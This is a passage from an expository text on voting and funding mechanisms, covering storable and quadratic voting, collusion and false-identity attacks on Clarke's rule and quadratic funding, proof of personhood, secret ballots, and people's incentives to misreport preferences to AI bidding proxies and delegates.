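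Casella proves that the scheme helps with two voters. With more voters she finds counterexamples, but her analysis suggests that the scheme should still help if the group is large enough, preferences are not too polarised, or the committee meets often enough. The best strategy also becomes hard to calculate, though this may not matter much in practice. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that subjects did not follow the equilibrium strategies but did cast more votes when they cared more, and efficiency was still very close to the theoretical prediction.

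### Matching reports to expected frequencies

Storable votes give the delegate only a rough idea of intensity. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005), Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that a group with enough similar decisions can do almost as well as if the delegate knew everyone's values. Their method puts a quota on each possible report.

In their example, two members face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member's value for each decision is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. With eight decisions, a member must report each value exactly twice. The delegate treats the reports as true and picks the outcome with the higher total, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

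A member can therefore lie only by swapping reports between decisions. Suppose Ana's true value is 2 for the lift and 1 for a bicycle shed. She could report 1 for the lift and 2 for the shed, but if she has no reason to expect different reports from Ben on the two, she would rather use her stronger report where she has more to gain. Swapping a positive value for a negative one would be even worse for her.

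The quota forces members to misreport some values. If Ana's true value is 2 for three of the eight decisions, she has to misreport one of them. With more decisions, the true frequencies come closer to the expected ones. In this example, a member has to misreport about 7% of her values with 100 decisions and about 0.7% with 10,000. The average total gain per decision then approaches the efficient figure of 0.875, compared with 0.75 under majority voting with coin tosses.

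Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a similar result for any number of members and a wide range of decisions. The delegate must apply a rule to the reports that no other rule could replace to make some members better off on average without making others worse off. There is then always an equilibrium in which members are about as truthful as the quotas allow, and the results of every other equilibrium approach the same target. A member who is as truthful as possible is also sure to get close to her target on average, whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later found that the original limit on the number of lies was too strict. The theorem holds with a looser limit, and the share of lies still shrinks towards zero.

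Linking decisions can help even where money alone fails, such as when a buyer and a seller are both free to walk away. If they bargain over many similar items at once, and each must report every possible value a fixed number of times, the efficiency loss approaches zero as the number of items grows. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined mechanism whose loss shrinks exponentially with the number of items, rather than polynomially as in the original.

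The quotas require the delegate to know how often members feel strongly. If the delegate expects members to feel strongly on half of the decisions and Ana does on three-quarters, she must repeatedly understate her values. The theorem also assumes that values are independent across members and decisions, and that a member's total welfare is the sum of her results. A tenants' association that settles a dozen loosely related matters a year is far from meeting these conditions.

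### Quadratic voting with voice credits

Voice credits need no such forecast. Each member receives the same number of credits and spends them on whichever issues she likes. Casting $v$ votes on an issue uses $v^2$ credits, so a member with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four.

Suppose a member has $C$ credits, values issue $k$ at $u_k$, and believes that one more vote on it changes the chance of acceptance by $p_k$. Her best choice is

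$$v_k = \sqrt{C}\;\frac{p_k u_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j u_j)^2}}$$

In quadratic voting with credits, a voter spends her whole budget because leftover credits are useless. If she thinks a vote has the same effect on every issue, she votes on each issue in proportion to how much she cares about it. But if she cared twice as much about every issue, the same budget would lead her to cast the same votes, so her votes show only how much she cares about one issue relative to the others.

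Suppose the tenants of Example A also have to decide whether to install a laundry room, and each has 100 credits. Negative numbers are votes against.

| Member | Value of the package | Value of the laundry room | Votes on the package | Votes on the laundry room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | −30 | +40 | −6 | 8 |
| Chloe | −10 | −24 | −3.8 | −9.2 |
| Total | +10 | +16 | +0.2 | −1.2 |

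The tenants accept the package, which a majority vote would have rejected. But they turn down the laundry room, although Ben would gain 40 from it and Chloe would lose only 24. Chloe has less at stake overall, so she can put most of her credits into this issue, while Ben has to divide his between two issues that matter a great deal to him. If his values doubled to −60 and +80, he would still cast 6 and 8 votes, and the delegate would still accept the package, which would leave the group worse off by 20.

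Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the vote. Equal allowances resolve the objection about legitimacy precisely because they ignore how much a member has at stake in total. Laurence and Sher compare the arrangement to joint owners agreeing how to divide several objects. No owner can claim a larger share by saying she cares more about all of them.

The value of a credit also depends on which issues are on the ballot. If the package were the only item, all three tenants would spend all their credits on it and it would lose by 20 votes to 10, just as it would lose a majority vote. It passes only because Ben and Chloe spend credits on the laundry room. Ana therefore has a good reason to put the laundry room on the ballot, even though she has no interest in it. Members also have to guess which votes will be close, since credits spent on a vote whose outcome is already certain are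 wasted. If later issues are still unknown, members must also guess how many credits to save.

The mathematical case is weaker for credits than for money. Lalley and Weyl's theorems cover a single decision in which members buy votes with something that has value outside the vote. Posner and Weyl acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had shown whether similar results hold for a series of decisions with artificial currency.

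### Credits in surveys and a legislature

The first large field test of voice credits was an opinion survey that David Quarfoot and colleagues published in 2017. They asked Americans about ten political issues and randomly assigned each respondent to a standard agree-or-disagree scale, to credits with a quadratic price, or to both. In every group, about two-thirds of the people who began the survey finished it, although those who used credits took about a third longer. They spent the extra time revising earlier answers.

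On the standard scale, many answers piled up at the two ends. With credits, they formed something closer to a bell shape. This proves little by itself, because a limited allowance prevents anyone from giving an extreme answer to every question. A better test came at the end, when respondents could ask for more information about particular issues. Among people who had given the same extreme answer on the scale, those who had cast more votes on an issue were more likely to ask about it. Credits therefore seem to measure real differences in intensity that the scale does not. Several of the researchers worked for a company that Posner and Weyl had co-founded to sell the software, so independent tests are especially valuable.

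Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues ran such a test in 2021, with two randomised experiments on the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared survey answers with what participants did when their choices had real consequences. Answers given with credits matched that behaviour more closely than ratings did, as long as participants had enough credits. But survey respondents have little reason to exaggerate, so neither study shows how people would use credits if the result mattered to them.

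Legislators do have such a reason. In 2019 the Democratic members of the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set priorities among more than 100 bills competing for limited funds. Each member had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay came first. The trial showed that politicians can produce a usable ranking this way. Without an independent measure of what the members wanted, it could not show whether the ranking was better than one from ordinary votes.

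### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2022), compared credits with majority voting on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk and asked about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Respondents first voted on each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

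Casella and Sanchez then assigned respondents at random to one of two schemes. The first was the simple version of storable votes also used in Casella (2011), *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, which gives each voter a regular vote on every proposition and a single bonus vote. The second was a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which respondents could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1 each, on three with a weight of 1.2, on two with 1.5, or on one with 2. These are close to the weights that four credits would buy at a quadratic price. To give respondents a reason to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

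Neither scheme changed any of the four results, although the immigration proposition failed under quadratic voting by only 124.6 to 124.4. A single set of four votes is weak evidence of how a rule performs in general, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each scheme by drawing respondents at random, with replacement, from the original sample. They measured each rule on a scale where deciding by coin toss scores 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%. The figures below are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes, one of which is that they vote as the respondents actually did.

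| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Score of majority voting in the same sample | 71% | 94% |
| Score of the scheme | 85% | 98% |
| Minority victories that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |

The last row covers simulations with at least one minority victory and gives the share in which the scheme did worse than majority voting. The two columns are hard to compare because majority voting happened to do much better in one sample than in the other. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the samples, quadratic voting scored 97%, storable votes 94% and majority voting 89%. The differences between average scores were not statistically significant.

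Respondents also concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, while the theory recommended it for only 24%. Quadratic voting worked better in these data when the researchers added a regular vote on every proposition, which brought it closer to majority voting and to storable votes.

The scores depend on the points, which respondents had no financial reason to report accurately. Casella and Sanchez gave everyone the same 100 points, partly to encourage honest answers and partly to keep differences of scale from distorting the totals. As a result, someone who cared strongly about all four propositions counted for no more than someone who barely cared about any. The experiment therefore could not detect mistakes like the one over the laundry room, where Ben loses because he has more at stake than Chloe.

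## Collusion and false identities

Under Clarke's rule, honesty is a tenant's best choice only if she acts alone and has a single account. In Example A, Ben and Chloe can agree to inflate their reported losses so that neither is pivotal. If each reports −100, they block the deal and pay nothing.

Ben can do this without Chloe's help if he opens a second account. A single report of −200 would cost him 40, because the others' values sum to +40. Two reports of −100 change the total by the same amount but cost him nothing, because either one would block the deal without the other. Ana could likewise get the deal for free with two accounts that each report +100, even if it were worth only 1 to her.

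### More accounts, smaller bills

In Example B, a member can use false accounts to claim a greater intensity cheaply. The table shows the results under Clarke's rule if the member with ideal 8 reports 8 from several accounts while the other four members are honest.

| Her accounts | Rate | Her loss | Her total payment | Loss plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 3.83 | 17.4 | 6.9 | 24.3 |
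| 4 | 4.88 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 6.21 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

With ten accounts, she gets the same rate as she would by using one account and claiming to care ten times as much as anyone else. That claim would cost her about 80. With ten accounts she pays 2.5 in total, because the charge for each account covers only the small extra movement it causes after the other nine have moved the rate. Rules without payments also fail, since she could move the median to 8 with five accounts.

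Colluders risk a loss if they misjudge the others, as Green and Laffont (1979) show with a similar three-person example in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*. If the deal were worth 150 to Ana, Ben and Chloe's reports of −100 each would still stop it, but both would be pivotal and would each pay 50, which is more than either stood to lose from the deal. If they exaggerated more, they would be less likely to have to pay, but could have to pay more.

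### What no payment rule can prevent

Green and Laffont prove that no efficient mechanism can make honesty the best choice for both every individual and every coalition. This is true even if we consider only coalitions of one size, such as pairs or groups of ten.

For Ben and Chloe, the reason is closely related to the budget problem. Each must face a Groves payment individually. To keep them honest as a pair, the delegate must also charge them jointly as if they were one member. Both conditions can hold only if

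$$V(r) = h_B(r_A, r_C) + h_C(r_A, r_B) - H(r_A)$$

As before, $V(r)$ is the highest reported total. The terms $h_B$ and $h_C$ are the parts of Ben's and Chloe's payments that they can't influence individually, and $H$ is the part that they can't influence together. Every term on the right omits Ben's report, Chloe's, or both. In the eight cases used earlier to test budget balance, $V$ is 0, 5, 25 and 35 when Ana's value is 35. If $V$ were a sum of such terms, $0 - 5 - 25 + 35$ would equal zero, but it equals 5.

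A delegate that knew who was colluding could treat each coalition as a single member, but colluders have no reason to tell it.

Green and Laffont also analyse collusion in large populations, assuming that members' values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. They find that each colluder should report roughly the coalition's total value as her own, so Ben and Chloe would each report −40. The gain per person from such lies shrinks towards zero as the population grows, as long as the coalition has fewer members than about the square root of the population.

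This reassurance covers only moderate lies, because Green and Laffont find the best report with a first-order condition, which misses the gains from enormous reports. Suppose there are 10,000 members and the total of their values has a standard deviation of 100. Two members who each report 500 will almost always get their way and almost never pay. Weyl makes the general objection that if reports have no upper limit, any two members can name values so extreme that neither is likely to be pivotal. A cap on reports would help, but he notes that it either makes the decision less sensitive to strong preferences or leaves it open to manipulation by slightly larger groups. With a cap of 5, two colluders could shift the total by only 10, but sixty could shift it by 300.

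In 2004, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara called an auction *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by bidding under several names. Suppose two rooms are for sale, and Ben would pay 100 for the pair, Ana would pay 80 for the pair, and neither wants just one. Under Clarke's rule, Ben wins if both bid truthfully. But if Ana bids 80 for each room from a different account, each account wins a room and pays 20, so she gets both for 40. Yokoo and his co-authors proved that no auction for combinations of goods can be both efficient and false-name-proof. They also showed that Clarke's rule is false-name-proof if, roughly, each additional bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present.

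Some rules for joint decisions are immune to false identities. If the delegate accepts only when nobody objects, each tenant already has a veto, and extra accounts add nothing to it. But this rule ignores how strongly each tenant feels.

### Mechanisms with weaker guarantees

Pairs can also exploit the expected-externality mechanism. In the version where each tenant has two equally likely values, suppose Ben would lose 30 from the deal and Chloe would lose nothing. If both report honestly, the delegate accepts the deal whatever Ana's value is. If Chloe falsely reports a loss of 10, the delegate rejects the deal whenever Ana's value is 35. This lowers Chloe's credit by 1.25 but saves Ben 15 on average, so he can easily pay her to lie.

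Weyl points out that two members of a large group can overturn a clear favourite almost for free. Suppose values are expected to sum to about 900, and two members each report −600. Together they reverse the decision, but neither report could plausibly do so alone, so the delegate charges almost nothing for each. A delegate that knows the range of possible values could refuse reports outside it, but members could still collude using reports within the range.

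The Groves–Ledyard rule is no better protected against collusion. In Example B with equal weights and a penalty rate of 10, the members with ideals 3 and 8 would send messages of 0.6 and 1.6 if each acted alone. If they maximise their joint welfare and the others don't react, both send 1.93. The chosen rate rises from 3 to 4.67, the pair gains 9.4, and the other three members lose 23.3.

### Joint purchases and split accounts under quadratic voting

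Members who buy votes at a quadratic price pay for them whether or not the votes are decisive, so colluders can't act for free. When the tenants voted separately on Example A, Ben bought 3 votes, Chloe bought 1, and Ana won with 5. If Ben and Chloe each count their joint loss of 40 when deciding how many votes to buy, each buys 4, and their 8 votes defeat Ana.

Weyl separates two effects of collusion between two voters. Dividing their purchases equally makes a given number of votes cheaper, because buying 2 votes each costs them 8 in total, while buying 3 and 1 costs 10. This only reduces the money collected. The harm to the decision comes from the extra votes, which the pair buys because each member now counts the other's benefit as her own.

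After refunds, Ben and Chloe each end up with +4.5. Without the agreement, Ben would have had −26 and Chloe +6, so he has to pay her at least 1.5 for her to take part.

One person with several accounts doesn't need to pay anyone. If he divides a sum $c$ equally among $k$ accounts, he gets

$$k\sqrt{c/k} = \sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{c}$$

votes instead of $\sqrt{c}$. Ben's 9 units buy 3 votes through one account and 6 through four, which is enough to defeat Ana even without Chloe. The refunds add to his gain, because the delegate shares each payment equally among the other accounts, and most of these now belong to him. He finishes with +17.2. Someone with no interest in the deal could also open accounts just to collect refunds, and rebates under Clarke's rule create the same temptation if the delegate pays them per account.

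Voice credits make false accounts even more powerful if each account receives a full allowance. With 100 credits per account, Ben can cast 10 votes on an issue from one account and 40 from four. Using $k$ accounts multiplies his votes by $k$, instead of the $\sqrt{k}$ he would get by splitting a single budget among them.

### How large a coalition has to be

Weyl estimates, again by approximation, how many colluders it would take to spoil quadratic voting in his example of the 2008 California referendum. He assumes the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the strongest feelings on one side.

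Three to seven people are enough to collude successfully under quadratic voting if nobody else suspects them. This is hardly better than Clarke's rule or the expected-externality mechanism, where two are enough. But Weyl argues that two forces make collusion harder under quadratic voting.

Members have a reason to defect. In Example A, Chloe would do best to buy 1 vote, but the agreement requires her to buy 4. By her own reckoning she would gain 9 by going back to 1 vote, and Ben would gain 1 by going back to 3. The gain from defecting grows with the square of the gap between the number of votes the coalition asks for and the number the member would choose alone. This is a strong check on collusion when the vote is evenly balanced, but a weaker one when one side is the clear favourite, because once one colluder has bought half the votes needed to overturn the result, the rest are well worth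 their price to the others. In Weyl's example with a favourite, a coalition needs nearly 100 members to withstand defection.

Other voters who suspect a conspiracy also expect a closer result and buy more votes, so the colluders have to spend more. With 100 colluders, Weyl estimates the inefficiency at about 0.5%, compared with 0.058% without collusion, and he thinks it would take about a thousand to do serious damage. Under Clarke's rule, outsiders don't react this way because honesty remains their best choice.

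Weyl estimates that one person posing as many would need one or two dozen accounts if nobody suspects the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people partly expect it.

These figures assume an enormous electorate, authorities who can detect large conspiracies, and a few people with extremely strong feelings. If values have a firm upper limit and one side is the favourite, defection gives no extra protection, and two colluders whom nobody suspects may be enough to overturn the result. If that takes about 7 votes, one opponent would have to pay about 50, but two could buy 3.5 votes each for a total of about 25. Any two members who would lose more than 25 between them could therefore profit, and such pairs are common.

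### Trading votes

Colluders may not need side payments if they can trade votes on several issues. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) find two methods for making trades that leave every vote total unchanged, while at least one colluder spends less and none spends more.

Members on opposite sides can agree to cut their votes by the same number. If Ana plans to cast 5 votes for the package and Ben plans to cast 3 against it, they can cut their votes to 2 and 0. The net vote is still 2 in favor, but Ana's cost falls from 25 credits to 4 and Ben's from 9 to 0.

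Members who support the same proposals to different degrees can save credits by evening out their votes. Suppose Ana casts 5 votes for a lift and 1 for longer courtyard hours, while Ben casts 1 and 5. Each spends 26 credits. If each instead casts 3 votes for each proposal, the totals stay at 6, but each spends only 18 credits. Georgescu and colleagues argue that almost any real electorate has such opportunities. The trades do no harm on the issues concerned, but members can use the credits they save to outvote everyone else on other issues.

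In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculate how much two voters gain by trading votes if they use their whole budgets. They study Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards useful projects after the fact. It once used a quadratic rule in which selected voters divided a fixed allowance of credits among the projects. If two voters each care about only one project, each can split her allowance equally between the two projects. Both projects then receive $\sqrt{2}$ times as many votes, or about 14 instead of 10 if each voter has 100 credits. Trading therefore helps a voter as much as a second account would, even where the organisers have checked every voter's identity.

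The trade requires Ana and Ben to trust each other. If Ben keeps his side of the bargain but Ana spends everything on her own project, hers gets 17 votes and his gets 7. Voters can punish such cheating if they meet repeatedly, but not if they are strangers who vote once.

*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) concludes that collusion appears impossible to avoid in voting, and compares colluding to forming a political party. Since parties are lawful and useful, a group that wants to forbid collusion must also decide how much ordinary cooperation to allow.

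### When accounts are free to create

False identities are especially easy to create in blockchain organisations. Members of a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) vote with tokens held in *wallets*, and anyone can create as many wallets as she likes. Most DAOs give one vote per token, which favours the rich. Some designers therefore propose concave rules, under which each additional token in a wallet adds less voting power than the one before. Under a quadratic rule, a wallet with $x$ tokens has $\sqrt{x}$ votes.

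Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that such rules fail against someone who splits her tokens. In their model, an attacker has $a$ tokens, pays a fixed cost $p$ to prepare, and pays $c$ for each wallet she fills and votes with. Each wallet must hold at least $m$ tokens. If a wallet with $x$ tokens has $f(x)$ votes, each token she spends yields $f(x)/(x+c)$ votes, so she chooses the balance that makes this ratio as high as possible. Her total is at most

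$$\kappa\,(a-p), \qquad \kappa = \sup_{x \ge m} \frac{f(x)}{x+c}$$

and when some balance achieves this best ratio, large attackers come close to the limit. Her power is then roughly proportional to her wealth.

Under the quadratic rule, an attacker gets the most votes by giving each wallet a balance equal to $c$, the cost of using it, so $\kappa = 1/(2\sqrt{c})$. If that cost is one token, an honest member with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, while an attacker with the same holdings can put one token in each of 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes. Multiplying both holdings by 100 multiplies the honest member's votes by 10 and the attacker's by 100. Raising the cost per wallet to four tokens halves the attacker's votes, but they remain proportional to her wealth. Minimum balances also change only the constant of proportionality.

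Bennett and colleagues examined the ten most recent completed votes in each of five DAOs as of April 2026. They calculated the cost of matching the combined voting power of all participants, first with one vote per token and then with a quadratic rule.

| Organisation | One vote per token | Quadratic rule, split wallets | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
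| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

More steeply concave rules did worse. If votes rise only with the fourth root of the balance, the factor for Uniswap exceeds 229,000.

The last column compares costs, not numbers of votes, and it combines two effects: splitting gives the attacker more votes, and the quadratic rule reduces the votes of large honest holders who use one wallet. Bennett and colleagues isolate the first effect for Uniswap, where the same $74,900 in a single wallet would buy only about 1/259 of the votes needed.

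The calculation assumes that honest members keep one wallet and vote as they did before. More of them might vote if an attack were visible, and if they all split their tokens across wallets too, the result would be close to one vote per token. The model also covers only rules that depend on wallet balances, so it doesn't apply to an association that gives equal credits to people whose identity it has checked.

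### Quadratic funding and its record of fraud

The best record of false accounts under a quadratic rule comes from *quadratic funding*, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl introduced for financing public goods. People donate to a project, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

A project receives 100, with no subsidy, if one donor gives 100, and 10,000 if a hundred donors give 1 each. Let $c_i$ be person $i$'s contribution and $u_i(F)$ the project's value to her when its total funding is $F$. She gives until $u_i'(F) = \sqrt{c_i}/\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}$. These fractions add up to 1, so the donors together value the last unit of funding at exactly what it costs, and self-interested donors reach the efficient amount.

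Under quadratic funding, a donor who splits 100 among four accounts raises the project's total from 100 to 400. If the project is her own, she makes a profit of 300.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted the formula soon after its publication. A typical Gitcoin round divides a fixed subsidy of $50,000 to $200,000 among the projects in proportion to what the formula would give them (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, 2025). False support for one project therefore takes money from the others.

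Owocki (2026) describes the fraud in *Identity Infrastructure*, an article published by Gitcoin. The first rounds, in 2019 and 2020, had essentially no identity checks, and he thinks they worked because there was too little money to attract attackers. In July 2023, a trial on the social network Lens offered a subsidy pool of $10,000, and false accounts appeared almost immediately. In a June 2023 round with more than 17,000 donors, over half seem to have donated mainly in the hope of receiving free tokens later. They broke no rules, but their donations were weak evidence of which projects they valued. Owocki does not explain how he got these figures.

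### Proving that each account is a person

The direct remedy is *proof of personhood*, a check that each account belongs to a different person. Gitcoin's version, Passport, scores users on evidence such as their social-media accounts and biometric checks. Owocki reports that Passport cut suspicious activity by about 60%, but adds that people can keep several accounts on the same service and that AI is making convincing false identities cheaper to produce.

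A stricter system can still fail. Idena, a blockchain that began in 2019, gave one vote and equal rewards to each verified person. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* that bots did not get through during their study period, which ended in May 2022, but warned that later AI models might solve the puzzles.

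The accounts belonged to real people, but other people often controlled them. "Puppeteers" paid participants to solve the puzzles and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per session. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards. Idena had discouraged users from selling their accounts by locking up part of their earnings, but users still rented them out. A founder of Idena co-wrote the paper, which makes its unflattering findings more credible.

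Verification had turned a problem of false identities into one of collusion. Bennett and colleagues add that verification deters attackers only if another verified account costs more than they would gain from it. They also see conflicts among privacy, openness to everyone, and resistance to fraud. They suggest combining a concave vote with other safeguards, such as a second vote weighted by token holdings or a minimum number of verified supporters.

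A tenants' association can check for false identities by comparing its members with the leases, but it cannot check as easily whether one neighbour is paying another for her vote.

### Secret ballots

If voters can't prove how they voted, a buyer can't be sure of getting what he paid for. Georgescu and colleagues consider this secrecy the main defence against collusion under quadratic voting. It makes defecting more tempting, because Chloe would rather buy 1 vote than 4 and can do so unnoticed when the ballot is secret.

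It helps little under Clarke's rule, because colluders there have less need to check on one another. Once Ben has reported −100, Chloe gains nothing by returning to an honest report of −10, so she has no reason to break the agreement.

Secrecy also requires more than hiding ballots from other voters. *QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which anyone can compute the result of a quadratic vote, but each voter learns only the result and her own ballot. Voters don't have to trust an official with their votes, and counting took at most about a quarter of a second in tests. This protects Chloe if she wants to keep her votes private, but it doesn't necessarily stop her from proving them to Ben if he pays her to. In a group of three, Ben could also work out her votes from the total if he knew how many Ana had bought.

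Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is meant to keep voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to. A voter can secretly replace her ballot, so a copy of an earlier one doesn't prove how she finally voted, but she has to trust a coordinator who can read the votes. Owocki says that MACI, which Gitcoin has used in one round, makes coordination computationally infeasible, but he gives no evidence. No secret ballot can stop someone who holds a voter's keys and votes for her. Bennett and colleagues also note that systems like QV-net remain just as vulnerable to people who split their votes among several wallets.

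### Discounts for supporters who resemble one another

Gitcoin's other remedy gives less weight to supporters who appear to be connected. Under ordinary quadratic funding, the subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors, and each pair adds $2\sqrt{c_i c_j}$. Miller and colleagues' *connection-oriented quadratic funding* sums over pairs of groups instead. A pair of groups adds to a project's subsidy only if each group includes donors to the project who don't belong to the other group.

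Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social ties, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. A donor who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, and her weight in each reflects how she divides her money.

Suppose an attacker gives 25 to her own project from each of four accounts. Ordinary quadratic funding would add a subsidy of 300, before Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit its pool. If the accounts support nothing else, the new rule adds nothing, because they all belong to one group. But if each account also gives 25 to a different second project, the new rule gives her own project a subsidy of 150. These extra donations cost her another 100, unless she controls the other projects too.

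From late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used the new formula or a mixture of it and ordinary quadratic funding. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. All thought the new formula distributed money better, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 donors who cared about one another to varying degrees, it also came closer to the efficient amount than ordinary quadratic funding did. But this evidence comes from the formula's designers, and they did not build it mainly to stop fraud.

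One of the managers pointed out a more basic flaw, which is that the formula penalises donors who independently agree on which projects are good, because they look just like donors who coordinate, whom it also penalises.

The same would happen to the tenants. Suppose the deal in Example A is worth only 35 to Ana, so rejecting it is efficient. If all three buy votes honestly, Ben's 3 votes and Chloe's 1 outweigh Ana's 3.5, and the deal is rejected. If the delegate suspects collusion and treats Ben and Chloe as a single account, their combined payment of 10 buys only about 3.2 votes. Ana then wins, and the delegate accepts a deal that leaves the group 5 worse off.

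## Reporting preferences to an AI delegate

A delegate that treats Ben and Chloe as a single account is interpreting their reports as well as adding them up. AI systems interpret reports all the time when they turn a few sentences or choices into bids, offers and refusals. Before deciding whether to describe herself honestly, a member has to consider what the system will do with the description.

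### A person and her own proxy

Dube analyses the case of a *proxy*, an automated agent that acts for one person. She gives it a report, and it converts the report into an action by a fixed rule. Let $\theta$ be her true preferences, $\pi(t)$ the action that follows a report $t$, and $U(a)$ her expected welfare from action $a$ when everyone else reports honestly. Let $R$ be the set of actions that at least one report leads to. Then

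$$\max_t U(\pi(t)) - U(\pi(\theta)) \;=\; \max_{a \in R} U(a) - U(\pi(\theta))$$

The left side is the most she can gain by misreporting. The right side is how much worse for her the proxy's action is after an honest report than the best action some report could have induced. The two are equal because choosing a report amounts to choosing an action in $R$, so both maxima run over the same actions.

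Dube claims only that the identity generalises and renames an earlier finding by Kolumbus and Nisan about learning agents in auctions.

Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 200, and her rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The table shows the most she can gain by misreporting to each of two simple proxies. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, and in a second-price auction she pays her rival's bid.

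| Proxy's rule | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bid the reported value | 33.3, by reporting 100 | 0 |
| Bid half the reported value | 0 | 16.7, by reporting 400 |

With the first proxy, an honest report in a first-price auction produces a bid of 200, which gains her nothing even if it wins. A bid of 100 would win a third of the time and gain her 100 when it did. In a second-price auction, 200 is already her best bid. With the second proxy, an honest report serves her well in the first-price auction but not in the second-price auction, because this proxy lowers her bid in both. A strategyproof auction therefore doesn't make it safe to be honest with a proxy unless the proxy also suits the auction.

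### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026, Dube tested 25 commercial language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Dube instructed each model to maximise a client's expected gain when bidding on the client's behalf in a first-price auction against a rival like the one above. Each model received 25 different reports of the client's value, from 50 to 650, and Dube recorded its bids. The client's true value was 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300.

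Dube then applied an artificial cap, without disclosing it to the models, that cut the part of any bid above 40 by 60%. When a client with a value of 200 reported honestly, a typical model bid 100, the best possible bid, and the cap reduced it to 64. If she reported 375 instead, the model bid 188, which the cap reduced to about 99, so she recovered almost everything she had lost.

Clients could gain by exaggerating their values to any of the 25 models. Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to the rival's maximum of 300. Their clients could gain an average of 5.79, roughly 15% of what the best bids would earn, by multiplying their true values by about 1.76. Across all the models, the average gain ranged from 2.24 to 5.79. The lowest gains came with smaller models that bid less accurately, so they aren't evidence that those models served their clients better.

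Without the cap, the 17 models would have made the best bid on an honest report, so their clients would have had no reason to exaggerate. Dube also tried five of the models in a second-price auction, where honesty would also have been best without the cap, and clients still had to inflate their values by an average of 1.54. The test confirms that the identity's arithmetic works with real model outputs. It doesn't show that existing assistants reward exaggeration, or that people would discover how to exploit them, since no human clients took part.

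### One delegate for many members

Dube's proxies each serve one person, so applying the identity to a shared delegate is an inference, but a small one, because the proof works for any fixed rule that turns reports into actions. If the delegate adds up free reports, the shortfall in Example A is 30 for Ben, who could have blocked the deal. In Example B, it is 25 for the member with ideal 8, who could have had her ideal rate. The delegate serves the sum of the members' values, so neither shortfall is a defect in it.

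The payment rule then has to give members a reason to report honestly. Under Groves payments, the decision that is best for the group is also best for each member, so the shortfall disappears. But this works only if the delegate treats the reports as true when it makes the decision and calculates the payments.

Suppose an AI delegate has learned to expect exaggeration and discounts every stated intensity by 20% before applying Clarke's rule. Acceptance is worth 35 to Ana, and Ben and Chloe honestly report losses of 30 and 10. If Ana also reports honestly, the delegate counts her gain as 28 and their combined losses as 32, so it rejects the deal. If she reports 43.75, the delegate counts 35, accepts, and charges her 32. She is then better off by 3, even though the deal leaves the group as a whole worse off by 5.

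Each member can undo the discount by multiplying her report by 1.25, since 80% of 1.25 is 1. If all three do so, the decision and payments are the same as under Clarke's rule without a discount. If only some of them know about the discount, an efficient deal can fail. Suppose Ana honestly reports her value of 50, while Ben and Chloe inflate their losses from 30 and 10 to 37.5 and 12.5. The delegate counts a gain of 40 and losses of 40, and rejects the deal because the total is not positive. If the delegate responded to inflated reports with a larger discount, members would have a reason to inflate them further.

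### Choosing how much to reveal

Members may also hold information back, because describing oneself to an AI system takes time and gives up privacy. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each have their own AI representative. A person's preference is a single number, $\theta$, such as her ideal exchange rate. Her representative starts with a guess $\mu$ based on people in general. If she reveals a share $\alpha$ of her information, its estimate is on average

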